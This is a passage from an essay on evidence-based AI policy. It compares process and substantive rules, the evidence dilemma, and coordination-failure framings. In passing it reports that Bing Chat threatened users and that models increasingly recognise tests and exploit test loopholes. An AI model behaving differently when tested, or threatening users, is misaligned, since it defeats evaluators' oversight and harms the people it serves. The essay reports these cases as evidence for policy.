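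A regulator therefore has a short list of firms to deal with, as the EPA did with the refiners who put lead in petrol. But government scientists could measure lead in people's blood without the refiners' help, whereas a model's developer holds most of the information about its failures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

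The fourth feature, irrational discounting, is the hardest to establish. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. This position gives near-term benefits a lot of weight, but it is not irrational in itself, since AI already helps in health care, education and research.

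Levin and colleagues could call climate policy irrational because scientists had worked out roughly how far emissions had to fall. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. A government would show something closer to present bias if it decided that a rule was necessary and then kept postponing it. The six-week delay at Anthropic is a small example of the opposite, because the company accepted an immediate disadvantage to reduce a later risk.

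### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

Governments faced the same choice in the first weeks of COVID-19, but they could expect more testing to improve their evidence. With AI, testing before release has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind will reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

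The dilemma is less severe for some rules than for others. Suppose a ban on a certain kind of model would lose benefits worth 50 and prevent harm of 100 if the danger is real. The ban is worth imposing only if the probability of danger is above 50 per cent. A rule that makes developers report serious incidents might impose a burden of 2 and, by helping officials to react sooner, prevent harm of 20, so it is worth imposing if the probability is above 10 per cent. Evidence that suggests a 30 per cent chance of danger would therefore justify the reporting rule but not the ban.

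### How much evidence to ask for first

The main dispute over evidence-based AI policy is how much proof a government needs before it acts. Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good.

They wanted research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous virus, for example, researchers should ask how much further a novice could get with it than with a search engine. They also proposed classifications of the ways AI could cause harm and of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions.

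Estimating how much harm AI adds requires the kind of comparison missing from Rittel and Webber's police example, between what happened and what would have happened anyway. This comparison works well for harms such as fraud, which people committed long before AI. It works less well for loss of control, because no earlier technology offers a useful baseline.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased and that a high standard of proof can prevent people from collecting better evidence. Companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and past experience provides little evidence about unprecedented failures. Casper and colleagues also find Bommasani and colleagues' milestones too vague, since existing catalogues of AI risks arguably meet one of them already.

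Casper and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Scientific ignorance may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had adopted nine in full, while the United Kingdom and the United States had adopted one each.

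By July 2025 Bommasani and his colleagues were also arguing that policy should speed up the production of evidence, and the two sets of proposals overlap considerably.

| Where evidence is missing | Bommasani and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Incentives for developers to test models, with outside evaluators | Compulsory registration and risk assessments, some by third parties |
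| After release | Monitoring of harms, with clear standards for reporting them | Compulsory monitoring and incident reports |
| Inside companies | Public disclosure of safety practices and test results | Public documentation, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent research | Legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith | Developers state whether they offer such protection |
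| Acting on the results | Plans that link particular findings to particular responses | Courts can compare a developer's records with those of its peers |

Bommasani and colleagues rely more on incentives and Casper and colleagues more on legal duties, but they disagree most about how much proof is needed to justify restrictions. Plans that link findings to responses might narrow that disagreement because, as with the triggers on the Thames, people who expect different futures can agree in advance what they would do in each.

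Casper and colleagues support their warning about delay with the history of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries called for more research to postpone regulation. The warnings were right in all four cases, so a fairer test would also include early alarms that proved mistaken or exaggerated, such as the concern about contaminated surfaces that led Thailand to install foot-operated lifts. They also point out that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had company ties that the statement did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not show that the statement's argument is wrong.

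Process rules have weaknesses too. A report prevents no harm unless officials have the skill and power to act on it. Casper and colleagues say that companies often avoid writing down dangers that might later come up in court, so reporting requirements need some way of checking the reports. People who supply evidence may also choose it to suit a policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American agencies, distinguishes people whose evidence narrows a regulator's choices from those whose evidence widens them.

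California's experience suggests that reporting rules are easier to agree on than safety duties. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among researchers around the world, also supports reporting systems that produce evidence.

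### Whether the label adds anything

Sceptics can give much of the same advice without calling AI a wicked problem. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) accepts that the speed and scale of AI are new, but argues that governments have long had to intervene in complex systems that adapt, such as ecosystems and economies. Its method came from a study of why engineering students dropped out of an Argentine university. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) starts from complexity theory and, like Doker, recommends institutions that learn and policies that allow for surprise.

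In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) explains the difficulty of governing AI as a coordination failure with five conditions: there are many independent actors; each can make a choice that harms the others; each gains from that choice whatever the others do; all would be better off if everyone refrained; and enforcement is hard. The second, third and fourth conditions make this a prisoners' dilemma like the chip game. Dasdan also scores several problems for severity and rates the governance of transformative AI as worse than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. The scores depend on Dasdan's own grading, so the ranking is weak evidence.

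Dasdan's conclusion about AI holds only if each developer gains by racing ahead whatever its rivals do. A company that expects a disaster to ruin it too may prefer to wait if its rivals also wait. Anthropic's behaviour is closer to this second case, since it delayed briefly on its own and asked Congress for a wider delay. If other companies think the same way, a rule that applied to all of them would need much less enforcement than Dasdan's account implies.

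Coordination models also assume that people know what they stand to gain or lose, but much of the dispute about AI is over what those gains and losses are. Someone who mainly fears unemployment and someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may both want developers to slow down, but they would ask for different evidence before letting developers speed up again. The idea of a wicked problem draws attention to this disagreement, which the five conditions leave out. But a regulator can identify it just as well by asking Pérez-Ortiz's two questions about each risk, without deciding whether AI as a whole is a wicked problem.
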